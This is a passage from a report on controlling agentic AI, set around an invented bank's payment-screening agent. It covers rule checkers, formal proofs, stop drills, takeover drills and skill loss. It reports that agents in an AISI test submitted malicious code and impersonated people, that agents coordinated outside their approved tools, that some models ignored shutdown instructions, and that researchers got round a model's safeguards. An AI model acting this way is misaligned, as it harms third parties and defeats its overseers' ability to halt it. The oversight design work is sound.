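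One VNN-COMP problem does involve language. A language model converts sentences into lists of 30 numbers, and a small network with 128 hidden units classifies them, for example by whether the writer is asking if they are talking to a robot. The tools try to prove that the small network gives the right label throughout a region around each known sentence's list of numbers. The proof does not cover the language model, which might place a new wording of the same question outside that region. Still, a small verified network could be a useful filter in front of a larger system.

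### The recurring check at the bank

The bank repeats the following procedure every month, and carries out the first two steps after any change to a tool or rule. All figures are invented.

1. **Recheck the rules against the tools.** An engineer confirms that each field still means what the rule assumes. If the payment tool starts to accept sterling, a release of £9,500 is worth more than €10,000 but has an amount below 10,000, so the checker would let it through without approval. If the design has changed, the engineer also runs the solver again.

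2. **Plant known violations.** In a test copy, the team submits payments that the checker must block: €10,000.01 without approval, a payment whose account number changed after approval, and two requests to a new payee at the same instant. It also submits some that must pass, such as exactly €10,000. VNN-COMP organisers test verifiers in a similar way. One set of problems consists entirely of properties with hidden counterexamples, so any tool that claims a proof there almost certainly has a bug.

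3. **Review what the checker blocked.** The rule on new payees blocks 300 payments in a month, about 14 each working day, which the analysts can handle. They find that 270 were honest, mostly deposits to builders and landlords. The bank considers a higher limit for payees whose identity it has verified, and first runs the new rule over three months of old traces to see which suspicious payments it would have missed.

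4. **Review what people overrode.** A second analyst re-examines a sample of the payments that someone released despite a block. If analysts override nearly every block within seconds, they have probably stopped reading the cases.

5. **Look for rules that never fire.** A rule of the form "if A, then B" is true whenever A never happens. A rule about payments marked "new payee" would therefore report perfect compliance if a software update had removed that mark. The team plants a violation for every rule that has been silent for three months. If the checker blocks it, the silence was probably genuine.

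### The argument over formal guarantees

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes extending proof to AI systems whose failure could be catastrophic. A world model would describe mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, and a safety specification would state which effects are acceptable. A verifier would then produce a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification within that world model. Such a proof would cover every situation in the world model, including those nobody thought of. Testers can try only some of the situations a system might meet, and an attacker or a very capable system may find one they missed.

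A formal check is only as good as its specification, though. The bank's checker provably enforces the limit on new payees, but the launderer still moves €45,000 out by Wednesday morning. Defenders of formal methods can reply that precise rules make such loopholes easier to find. If an engineer had asked the solver whether €45,000 could reach a new payee within three days, it would have produced a schedule much like the launderer's. This is a good reply, but it depends on someone thinking to ask that question.

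The world model is a bigger difficulty. The bank needs only an exact model of its own ledger to prove that the limit holds, but proving that no money ever reaches a sanctioned person would require a model of who secretly owns every company. Dalrymple and colleagues allow world models to include uncertainty and guarantees to bound the probability of harm. The bank could, for example, assume the worst about any company whose owners it can't confirm. That might mean blocking a large share of honest payments, and the guarantee would still depend on the ownership records being right.

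Other harms break no rule because nobody thought to write one, as with the small business that closed after the agent held its loan for two weeks. Listing the actions the agent may take, instead of those it may not, prevents some of these harms. An agent that can only release, hold or refer payments cannot delete the customer database. But the list does not prevent harm from permitted actions, such as holding a payment.

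A checker also misses anything that doesn't pass through it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face communicated through an improvised message board, which rules on their approved tools alone would not have covered. Richard and colleagues warn that agents may choose tools and sources while running, and that operators may add further agents after certification. An organisation can close the other routes, so that the agent's machine can reach only the checker. It then has to test that isolation by trying to make a payment from the agent's machine that bypasses the checker.

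Language models seem too large for proofs about the models themselves for now. The bank can still guarantee its approval rule with a proof about the checker, which is a small program, and evidence that the agent cannot bypass it. This is achievable today, and in my invented case it would be worth the effort because one large unapproved payment could cost more than the proof.

AI may also make proofs easier to produce. Ladner and colleagues report that a team used the AI coding tool Claude Code to build Vibecheck, the verifier that came second in the 2026 competition, in two months. AI has so far been less reliable at writing the rules, judging by the 29% of hazards that o1's rules missed. The difference may persist, because a separate program can check a finished proof step by step, but a person who knows the work still has to decide whether a rule expresses what people want.

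## Stop drills: showing that the system can be halted

A rule checker blocks actions one at a time, and only if they break a written rule. Suppose the fictional bank's sanctions index starts returning "no match" for every name. The agent would release payments to sanctioned people without breaking the rules on approvals or new payees, so the bank would have to halt the agent. Staff rehearse this in a stop drill.

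### The stages of a stop

The phrase "kill switch" suggests a single action, but a stop has several stages, and each can fail separately.

| Stage | It ends when | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | A person understands that something is wrong | The alarm goes to an inbox that nobody reads |
| Decide | Someone with authority orders the stop | The person on duty waits for a manager |
| Command | The order reaches every control that must act on it | The password for the stop has expired |
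| Revoke access | The tools refuse the agent's credentials | A session that the agent opened earlier stays valid |
| Halt delegated and queued work | Nothing the agent started is running or waiting to run | A scheduled job starts an hour later |
| Verify | Independent records show that the effects have ceased | Staff trust the agent's status light |
| Repair | The team has reversed or reported the effects | The money has already reached another bank |
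| Authorise restart | A named person accepts the evidence that the fault is gone | The agent restarts with the same fault |

An organisation can settle much of the decision stage in advance. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advises teams to work out before deployment who can stop an agent if something goes wrong.

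Some models have failed to follow shutdown instructions in controlled tests, so the stop must work even if the model does not comply. At the bank, the stop order should therefore go to the payment service, which can reject the agent's requests whatever the agent does.

### Why ending the agent's process is not enough

The NCSC published further advice on 20 August 2026, which Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* describes as interim until formal guidance is ready. The agency wants organisations to be able to "pull the plug" on agents immediately. Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* reports the agency's warning that this may require more than stopping the AI process. The agency also suggests controls that quickly restrict network access and interrupt communication between the agents and the model infrastructure.

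Each of these measures leaves a gap. If the bank ends the agent's process, the agent's credentials stay valid, and any helper program that holds them can still make payments. Cutting one machine's network connection does not stop a job the agent has already handed to another machine. Cutting off the model prevents new decisions, but an ordinary script the agent wrote earlier will keep running because it does not need the model.

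Suppose the agent has scheduled a script to recheck 40 held payments at 14:00 and release any that the sanctions index clears. Staff notice that the index is faulty and end the agent's process at 13:30. At 14:00, the script still runs, checks all 40 payments against the faulty index and releases them.

Lu (2026), in *Safe AI Evaluation*, proposes a "coordinated shutdown" to deal with such leftovers. The surrounding software records every task the agent starts or delegates and the permissions each task uses, and the agent cannot change this record. When someone orders a stop, a shutdown controller uses the record to cancel running and pending tasks, disable schedules and revoke access. It also disables saved instructions and settings that could restart the work. A separate verifier then checks for anything still running, waiting or able to log in.

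The order of these steps can matter. Lu gives the example of a program that starts a task when it stops receiving a regular signal from the agent. Stopping the agent would start that task, so the controller has to disable the task first. If a service must continue, a trusted replacement has to take over before the agent stops.

Lu, of the Australian research agency CSIRO, designed this scheme for test environments and reports no measurements of how well it works. The scheme depends on complete records. If some are missing, the operator may have to stop unrelated work as well to be sure of stopping everything that needs to stop.

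### Agents that work together

Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* argues that organisations must drill agents while they work as a team. Testing them one at a time can miss how they keep each other running.

Suppose the bank adds a second agent that reads invoices for the payment-screening agent. If the screening agent fails to answer three messages, the invoice agent assumes the screening agent has crashed and starts a new copy. Each agent stops correctly in its own drill. Then, in a real emergency, staff stop only the screening agent, and the invoice agent soon starts a new copy of it.

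Stopping agents one after another also takes time. About 1,200 agents exchanged messages in the Hugging Face incident described earlier. At ten seconds each, stopping that many would take 3 hours and 20 minutes, and agents still running could restart the ones already stopped. It is faster to cut off something they all need, such as the model, the network or a shared set of credentials, and then look for anything still running.

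### Two real stops

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests the capabilities of advanced AI models. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a July 2026 evaluation in which it ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times across several models. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the worst of these, an agent submitted malicious code to a public software project and posed as several people to press the maintainer to accept it.

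On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes. Within an hour of the alert, they had ended all the runs and isolated the machines. They also disabled internal access to the most capable models.

The response was quick, but the unsanctioned activity had begun on 25 July. Nearly all the delay came before anyone noticed, so a faster shutdown procedure would have saved less than an hour. AISI says it caught the activity through general monitoring, and that it could have flagged or blocked it sooner with monitoring built for the evaluation.

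Ending the runs did not remove what the agents had left on the internet. One agent had posted instructions for reusing its accounts and files, and later agents had found and used them. AISI worked with GitHub, which hosted this material, to remove it and notify the users involved. This account comes from AISI itself, which was still working out the scope of an independent review by METR when it published the report.

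The stockbroker Knight Capital took about 45 minutes to stop a much more expensive failure on 1 August 2012. Its software was conventional, but the case shows what can happen when staff try to repair a system before halting it. According to an October 2013 order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, Knight had installed new order-routing code on only seven of its eight servers. When the market opened, customers' orders triggered an obsolete function on the eighth, which kept sending new orders because it did not register that the customers' orders had already been filled. The system made more than 4 million trades while processing 212 customer orders, and Knight lost over $460 million.

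Before the market opened, Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error. The firm had not designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them. Later, staff tried to fix the fault by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly, which activated the obsolete function on those servers too. According to the Commission, Knight had no procedures to guide staff through such an incident. If staff had practised disconnecting the router before looking for the cause, the loss would probably have been much smaller.

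### Designing the drill

A team can plan a drill in the following order. The bank's details are invented.

1. Define the scope. The plan lists the agents, helper programs and queues that must stop, and the safe state they should end in. At the bank, incoming payments must wait. If they went out unscreened whenever the agent was off, stopping it could do more harm than leaving it on.
2. Choose the environment. In a test copy with simulated payments, the team can safely try dangerous faults. A short live test can then show whether the real controls work. Turner reports that the NCSC suggests running early agent experiments in office hours, when more people can watch, and the same precaution suits live drills.
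3. Decide who will know. If staff expect the drill, they will be waiting at the controls, so it mainly tests the equipment. An unannounced drill also tests how quickly they notice a problem and decide what to do. A few people still have to know, so that nobody reports an invented emergency to the police.
4. Inject a fault. In the test copy, the sanctions index starts to answer "no match" for every name. On the live system, the team raises a false alarm and leaves the index alone.
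5. Appoint observers. One times the staff, another watches the payment ledger, and a third looks for running tasks and valid credentials. They use synchronised clocks and do not help.
6. Fix the pass criteria. The payment service must refuse the agent's requests within one minute of the order. No task that the agent started may still be running or scheduled, and the team must account for every payment instruction since the fault began.
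7. Agree an abort rule. Any observer can end the drill with a set phrase if a real incident begins or the test copy sends out real money. A live halt must end after 15 minutes, when 500 payments will be waiting.
8. Write the report. It gives the time for each stage, the number of payments affected, and every failure with an owner and a date for the retest.

Teams can run three kinds of drill, which differ mainly in how much of the real system they use.

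| Drill | What staff do | What it can show | What it leaves untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tabletop | Talk through an invented emergency | Whether people know who decides, whom to call and what has to stop | All the technical controls, and the time each stage really takes |
| Simulated | Stop a test copy after an injected fault | How long each stage takes, and whether the controls catch delegated and queued work | Anything that differs in the live system, such as an expired password |
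| Live | Briefly halt the real agent | Whether the real credentials, queues and network blocks work | The response to a dangerous fault, which would be reckless to inject |

A tabletop drill is a sensible start because it takes only about an hour and often reveals that two people each thought the other could order the stop. But it shows very little about whether the equipment works, so a bank that held only tabletop drills could go for years with a stop that did not work.

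Even live drills provide little statistical evidence. If the bank holds one a month and all 12 in a year succeed, the failure rate could still be as high as 22% under the zero-failure bound. The bank can get better evidence about individual controls by testing them automatically, for example by revoking a test credential several hundred times. It still needs the full drills to check whether people and controls work together.

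### The bank's drill, minute by minute

In this invented simulation, the index develops its fault at 10:00. Payments arrive at the usual 2,000 an hour, or about 33 a minute, and we assume for simplicity that the agent releases all of them.

| Stage | Ends at | Duration | Payments the agent releases meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | 10:04 | 4 minutes | 133 |
| Decide | 10:10 | 6 minutes | 200 |
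| Command | 10:10:30 | 30 seconds | 17 |
| Revoke access | 10:12 | 90 seconds | 50 |

The stop took 12 minutes, and 400 payments went through in that time. Half of them went through during the decision, because the shift leader had to find a manager. If the shift leader could order the stop alone and took one minute to decide, 167 fewer payments would go through. Cutting the revocation from 90 seconds to 10 would prevent only 44.

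The agent's status light turned red at 10:12, but the ledger shows payments going out until 10:15. The payment service runs three minutes behind the agent, so 100 instructions were still in the service's queue when the agent lost access. All 100 went out because nobody froze the queue.

This delay also makes it easy to misidentify the faulty payments. Between 10:00 and 10:12, 400 payments left the bank, which is also the total number of faulty payments that left. But the agent had released the first 100 before the fault began, and another 100 faulty payments left after 10:12. A team that worked from a list of those 400 would try to recall 100 sound payments and miss 100 faulty ones. It should instead list every instruction the agent sent from 10:00 onwards and determine whether each one left the bank, stayed in the queue or is unaccounted for.

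Freezing the queue prevents some of the damage. The number of payments it saves is

saved = r × (d − f)

where r is the number of payments a minute, d is the delay in the queue, and f is the time from revoking the agent's access to freezing the queue. The formula applies if f is less than d. Doing both at the same moment saves 33.3 × 3 = 100 payments. Freezing the queue two minutes later saves only 33. If staff freeze it as soon as the command arrives, 90 seconds before the revocation takes effect, f is −1.5 and they save 150.

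The bank should therefore freeze the queue first. If it also let the shift leader decide, the agent would send 233 faulty instructions, of which only 83 would leave the bank. Neither change needs faster equipment.

An automatic stop could do better still. The bank could send the index a known sanctioned name every minute and freeze the queue after two wrong answers. That would take about two minutes, less than the queue's three-minute delay, so no faulty payment would leave. There would be occasional false alarms, but a false stop of five minutes would delay about 167 payments, whereas rescreening 400 released payments by hand would occupy all six analysts for nearly four and a half hours. An automatic stop would not help with instant payments, which leave almost as soon as the agent releases them.

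### How often people stop harmful systems

*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) examines how often anyone interrupts an AI system that is causing harm. Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University, took 1,400 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses. Two AI models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, separately classified each incident by what had stopped the system and what could have stopped it. Perez settled their disagreements using rules he had set in advance. He excluded 187 incidents in which AI was only incidental to the harm, leaving 1,213.

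| Outcome | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Someone or something stopped the system | 241 | 20% |
| A stop was available, but nobody used it | 340 | 28% |
| A stop was technically possible, but nobody had the legal or institutional authority to require it | 506 | 42% |
| The technology for a stop did not exist | 126 | 10% |

Nobody stopped the system in 972 of the incidents (about 80%), although a usable stop was available in 340 of them. Perez gives an example from outside AI of people not using an available stop. In February 2026, a man was caught in an escalator at a station near Boston and later died. Passengers had gone by for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button.

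Automatic cut-offs inside the system accounted for only 32 of the 241 stops. Companies withdrew the system in 76 cases, government agencies ordered it to stop in 58 and courts in 41, and platforms or cloud providers cut it off in 34. This suggests that drills should involve the managers and suppliers who can order or carry out a stop, as well as the engineers.

Agentic systems more often lacked the technology for a stop. Perez found 35 incidents in which a stop was possible but absent, and in 30 of these the missing part was technical. Most of the 30 involved vehicles or robots and only six involved software agents, so they are weak evidence about a system like the bank's.

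The 80% figure describes this database and should not be applied to AI systems in general. If a company quietly stops a faulty system before it does harm, the case is less likely to be reported. Perez also did not count withdrawals as stops if they came after the harm was complete. In 2016, a security robot hit a child in a shopping mall, and the mall took its robots out of service within days. Perez classified this as no stop, although a collision leaves almost no time to intervene.

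The classifications are uncertain. The two models' labels matched in 80% of incidents on what had stopped the system, but in only 60% on whether a stop was feasible. Perez rechecked 24 difficult cases where the labels matched and changed five. The number of missing legal powers is also large partly because he counted deepfakes and similar content as a legal problem, although he accepts that nobody can reliably screen out such content beforehand. The overall finding that people rarely interrupted these systems is fairly solid, but the way incidents are divided among the last three rows of the table is much less certain.

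### Legal duties and proposals

Perez also surveyed forty laws, standards and company policies on AI and found binding requirements for a stop in only seven. Three of the seven, from the EU, South Korea and Vietnam, apply to a system in operation, while the others mostly concern suspending a service. None fully explains how to coordinate a stop, what evidence to preserve or when the system may restart.

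Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to suspend it in some circumstances, but neither article requires a drill. Like the Act's logging duties, these duties don't apply until the postponed deadlines, and they may not cover the bank's agent.

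The EU's 2017 regulation on algorithmic trading is much more specific. An investment firm that trades by algorithm must have a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on every trading venue it uses. The firm must also know which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order. Every year it must assess its own trading systems, controls and continuity arrangements and write a validation report. These rules do not cover payment screening, but the bank could borrow their approach because they define the stop by its effect on orders and require regular review.

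California has proposed the most direct requirement to keep testing a shutdown mechanism. On 18 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to develop recommendations on a kill switch for the most advanced models. One proposal would have an independent organisation keep verifying that the switch works, according to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026). The order itself did not require a switch, according to The Korea Times' *California governor signs executive order to develop AI 'kill switch'* (2026).

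The agencies' recommendations followed in November. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that developers of large AI systems would have to show that they can shut down their models in an emergency. State officials could also order a shutdown. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* adds that officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing control. The order would take effect at once, but the developer could challenge it in court.

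None of this is law yet. Saxena, in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*, reported on 26 November that the administration had drafted legislation and that Newsom wanted lawmakers to pass it before he leaves office. Legislators can begin introducing bills on 7 December, according to CalMatters. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to perform a "full shutdown", but Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

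Members of Congress introduced an AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026. Perez wrote in early October that Congress had not enacted any federal system for stopping AI.

### Objections to relying on a stop

Perez objects to the phrase "kill switch" because many different parties control an agentic system. A model's developer, a cloud company and a customer may each be able to halt only part of it, leaving the rest running. He proposes a legal duty to maintain the ability to stop the system at every point where it can be halted, along with emergency powers over the underlying infrastructure. This would help with hosted systems, but it cannot recall an open-weight model that thousands of people have downloaded. The bank's problem is easier because all its payments go through one service that it controls.

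Stopping a system can also do damage. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. Perez notes that the company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone and did not fully restore access until 1 July. An organisation has more choice if it can stop part of a system and leave the rest running. The bank, for example, withdraws only the agent's power to release payments. California's recommendations similarly call for the least restrictive measure that removes the threat. Even a partial stop delays honest customers, and how long they wait depends on how well people can take over the work.

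A stop is also an attractive target for attackers, who could disable it to keep a faulty agent running or trigger it to halt the bank's payments at will. To reduce the risk of sabotage, the bank can keep the controls on a separate system that the agent and its ordinary administrators cannot change. To limit the harm from false stops, it can design the stop only to take powers away, so that anyone who misuses it can delay payments but not send them. Some drills should include a forged stop order, to test whether staff recognise it and restart safely.

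Requiring a second person to confirm every stop would make misuse harder, but a two-minute confirmation would let about 67 more payments through in each real emergency. The bank would probably do better to let one person stop the agent and require two to restart it.

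## Takeover drills: showing that people can do the work without it

After a successful stop drill, the agent is halted and customers' payments are waiting for someone to screen them. At the fictional bank, six analysts must take over the screening, most of which they have left to the agent since the bank approved it. A takeover drill measures how much of the agent's work the analysts can do and how many mistakes they make.

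### What people need in order to take over

According to Srivastava, a person can intervene effectively in an AI system's work only with enough information, time, competence, authority and independence. To do the whole job themselves, people also need enough colleagues, and tools that work without the system. While the agent is running, a bank can lack any of these and not notice.

When the analysts open a case, they normally see the agent's summary of possible sanctions matches, the customer's usual payments and the invoice. Without the agent, they have to look all this up themselves, and they can't if the search screen sends its queries through the agent. Their accounts may let them approve a payment that the agent proposes but not release one themselves. The newest analyst may have joined after the team started using the agent and may never have screened an ordinary payment by hand. Even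 with working search, the right permissions and training, six people are far too few to handle all the payments the agent normally screens.

### Running the drill

The bank could run the drill in this order. The details are invented.

1. Choose the loss. A fault at the model provider may last hours, while a government order may last weeks. If the bank itself halts the agent because it suspects an error, people also have to recheck what the agent has already released. The plan names one of these and lists the tools that would still work.
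2. Withdraw the system. Staff cut off the agent and remove everything it produces, including case summaries and risk scores. If this morning's scores stay on the screen, analysts will use them.
3. Run long enough to exhaust the easy reserves. In the first hour, managers take cases, analysts skip their breaks and everyone postpones other work. None of that lasts, so the drill should run for at least four hours and include a change of shift.
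4. Measure errors and backlog. Every half hour, an observer counts the waiting cases and notes the age of the oldest. The team also mixes in 40 test payments whose correct handling it knows, because tired people can keep a queue short by approving everything.
5. Restore the system. Staff first compare the agent's queue with the payment ledger. If an analyst has released a payment by hand and it is still in the queue, the agent could send it again.
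6. Review the results. The team replaces the assumptions in its plan with what it measured, such as the minutes each case really took. Missing permissions and broken tools get owners and retest dates, as in a stop drill.

A full withdrawal delays real customers, so the bank might start with one analyst and a sixth of the traffic, about 333 payments an hour, while the other five analysts support the agent as usual. This shows how fast and accurately a person works alone, but not whether the search tools can handle six people at once or whether one manager can answer everybody's questions. To test those, the bank needs an occasional full drill on a quiet day, with an agreed limit on how long any customer waits.

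### The bank's backlog

Without the agent, the bank falls back on simple rules in ordinary software, which clear payments such as a customer's usual rent to a landlord of many years. Suppose these rules clear 90% of payments. The remaining 200 an hour go to analysts who can handle 90, so the queue grows by 110 an hour:

backlog = (200 − 90) × hours without the agent

After four hours without the agent, 440 cases are waiting. Once the agent is back, the analysts can handle 90 cases an hour, but 60 of those are again approvals. They clear the backlog at 30 cases an hour, which takes nearly 15 hours. Each hour without the agent therefore adds about three hours and 40 minutes of recovery. A one-hour drill would not reveal this problem, because the whole team could clear the 110 waiting cases with about 75 minutes of overtime.

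These figures are probably too optimistic. The analysts normally use their spare capacity of 30 cases an hour for payments that the agent refers to them. If the agent refers 20 an hour, the analysts can clear only 10 backlog cases an hour, which takes 44 hours. The rate of 15 cases an hour also assumes that the agent has prepared a summary. If a case takes six minutes instead of four without a summary, the team handles only 60 an hour during the outage. After four hours, 560 cases are waiting, and clearing them at 30 an hour takes nearly 19 hours.

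The bank can add staff or narrow the rules so that people have fewer payments to handle. In the table, the extra staff leave when the agent returns.

| Analysts | Share the rules clear | Cases an hour for people | Waiting after four hours | Hours to clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 90% | 200 | 440 | 14.7 |
| 10 | 90% | 200 | 200 | 6.7 |
| 14 | 90% | 200 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 93% | 140 | 200 | 6.7 |
| 6 | 95% | 100 | 40 | 1.3 |
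| 10 | 93% | 140 | 0 | 0 |

Narrowing the rules so that 93% of payments skip review, up from 90%, reduces the queue as much as adding four analysts would, without adding wages. But over four hours, it lets 240 more payments leave without a person or the agent looking at them. If the bank should have held one in 100 of those, two or three bad payments get out. A manager should decide whether that is acceptable before an emergency, because by the third hour of a growing queue they will find almost any rule too strict.

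The order in which the analysts take cases also matters. Suppose the rules never clear a payment above €10,000, so that 60 of the 200 cases are large. If the analysts take those first, the 440 waiting cases are all smaller payments, which the agent may release without approval. A second copy of the agent, working at the usual speed, could screen them in under 15 minutes. This works only if the bank trusts the agent again, which it may not if it took over because it suspected an error.

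### The loss of Fable 5 in June 2026

Users of Anthropic's newest models had an unplanned takeover test in June 2026, when the company withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under the government order mentioned earlier. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, late evening in Europe. The order took effect at once, so customers had no time to prepare.

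According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government imposed the controls because it had learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify software vulnerabilities. The cause was unrelated to how customers used the models. Anthropic argues that the finding was minor, because less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities. The government lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, after 18 days, and users regained access on 1 July, after 19. Some US organisations got Mythos 5 back sooner, after an approval on 26 June. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, rounds the gap down to two weeks.

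This was a mild test. Anthropic had released both models only three days before the order, and its other models stayed available, so most customers could return to whatever they had used the week before. Even so, a writer at the technology site ServeTheHome reported that the suspension stopped a software development project because the older models Opus 4.7 and 4.8 were much less accurate on it. This is one person's experience, so it doesn't show how users in general coped.

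An outage this long would make the bank's four-hour plan useless. There were 12 working days between the order and Fable 5's return. If the backlog grew by 110 payments an hour for ten hours a day, 13,200 would be waiting at the end, and the analysts would need 44 working days to clear them. For an outage lasting weeks, the bank needs a substitute model that it has tested in advance. The security executive Gary Barlet, quoted in ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, likewise advises organisations to look for alternative models and avoid unnecessary dependence on one provider.

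A legal commentary on Mondaq recommends testing the plans for such a loss, including manual workarounds. It also quotes Anthropic's standard terms, under which the company accepts no liability for what a suspension costs a customer. Customers could not have judged their exposure by whether the order applied to them, because Anthropic disabled the models for everybody, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig points out.

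Fable 5 had also changed when it came back. Anthropic had added a safety classifier that blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding, and the service passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8. Before switching its agent back on, a bank would have to repeat the tests affected by these changes, because the configured system would differ from the one it lost.

### Whether people lose skills when AI helps them

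The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the colon with a camera. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish clinics. In late 2021 the clinics introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen, and from then on the date of each examination determined whether it was on.

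The researchers compared 795 examinations from the three months before the software was introduced with 648 from the three months after, all done without the software. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of the earlier examinations and 22.4% of the later ones. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

The timing makes this hard to interpret. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the clinics used the freed capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 examinations in the second period, nearly twice as many as in the first. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for some differences between the patients, but Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, thinks other differences probably remain. She also notes that the study lacks data on how long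 the doctors spent inspecting the colon, which can greatly affect what they find.

A secondary result of the study adds to the doubt. With the software on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, a lower rate than they had achieved without it a few months earlier. If the later patients had fewer adenomas, the later rates would be low both with and without the software. The same pattern would appear if the doctors had become less attentive in general, so the result does not settle the question.

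Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre España's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), also advised caution about blaming AI alone. The researchers largely accept this, and called their work "hypothesis-generating" in their reply to van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) and others who had written to the journal. A later review of AI and clinical reasoning, *Augmentation or erosion?*, found no other direct evidence that clinicians lose skills in this way.

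A Norwegian trial has since found no loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before they used similar software, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before they used the software and 27.2% after it was taken away. For the seven less experienced doctors, the share rose from 31.9% to 36.3%, but the rise disappeared after adjustment for differences between doctors.

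The two studies may be compatible, because the Polish doctors were still using the software on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade once the software is gone. Their trial also does not rule out a real effect, since the 95% interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28% to about 23%. On present evidence, a loss of skill among experienced people is plausible but unproven.

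If the Polish result is real, lack of practice is unlikely to explain it, because those doctors still did 47% of their examinations without the software and the fall appeared within three months. A change in habits, such as waiting for the software to point something out, would fit better. The bank would then need to check how attentive its analysts are on ordinary days, as well as whether they remember how to screen a payment.

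### How quickly unused skills fade

Psychologists have studied skill loss for much longer. *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) combined 189 results from 53 articles. After more than a year without practice, performance had fallen by 1.4 standard deviations on average. If scores follow a bell curve, a typical person then does worse than about 92% of the group did before the break. Performance fell more on mental tasks and tasks that demand accuracy than on physical ones, which is a concern for payment screening. But the bank's analysts still see difficult cases every day, so they should lose less skill than someone who has stopped completely.

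*Optimal Training Frequency for Acquisition and Retention of High-Quality CPR Skills* (Anderson, Sebaldt and colleagues, 2019) reports a randomised trial in which hospital staff were assigned to practise CPR every one, three, six or twelve months. After a year, 58% of those who practised monthly performed excellently, compared with 26%, 21% and 15% of those who practised every three, six and twelve months. CPR is very different from sanctions screening, and only 26 people in the monthly group finished the trial, but the results are reasonable evidence that yearly practice does little to maintain a skill that people rarely use.

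A yearly drill therefore seems frequent enough to test the bank's plan, tools and staffing, but too rare to keep the analysts in practice. The earlier formula for test intervals does not help much here because it describes faults that appear suddenly, whereas skill fades gradually. The bank could add two hours a month in which each analyst screens ordinary payments with the agent's summaries and decisions hidden. For six analysts, this takes 12 hours a month, or 180 cases. Van de Sande and colleagues propose much the same for hospitals, with scheduled practice while the AI is off and separate records of staff performance with and without it.

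### Drills on the grid, at nuclear plants and in aviation

Three industries have long required people to practise for the loss of equipment or for emergencies. The table gives the main North American rules.

| Who | How often | What they have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Operators of grid control centres | Every year | Time the move to backup arrangements, then work with them for at least two continuous hours |
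| Nuclear plants | A full exercise every two years, with drills in between | Respond to a simulated accident, hold a formal critique, and repeat the exercise if it does not adequately test the plan |
| Airline pilots | Three take-offs and landings every 90 days, plus recurrent simulator training | In the simulator, fly an instrument departure and arrival by hand, among other manoeuvres |

The grid rule, standard EOP-008-2 of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, took effect in 2019 and is the closest model for the bank. The operator must plan to move to its backup within two hours, and the backup must not depend on the main control centre. A similar rule at the bank would have exposed a search screen that sends its queries through the agent. The two-hour minimum for a drill would be too short, though, because only 220 cases would be waiting by then.

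The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission sets the nuclear requirements, and details may change because it has been rewriting its rules since a presidential order of May 2025. One long-standing requirement worth borrowing is that plants vary their scenarios so that staff cannot rehearse the expected response. If the bank's drill always began at ten on a Tuesday with a fault at the provider, the analysts would soon get good at that scenario without necessarily being able to handle others.

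In aviation, the binding rules cover training and recent experience. The Federal Aviation Administration encourages airlines to let pilots fly by hand during ordinary flights when conditions are suitable, but it does not set a minimum number of hours.

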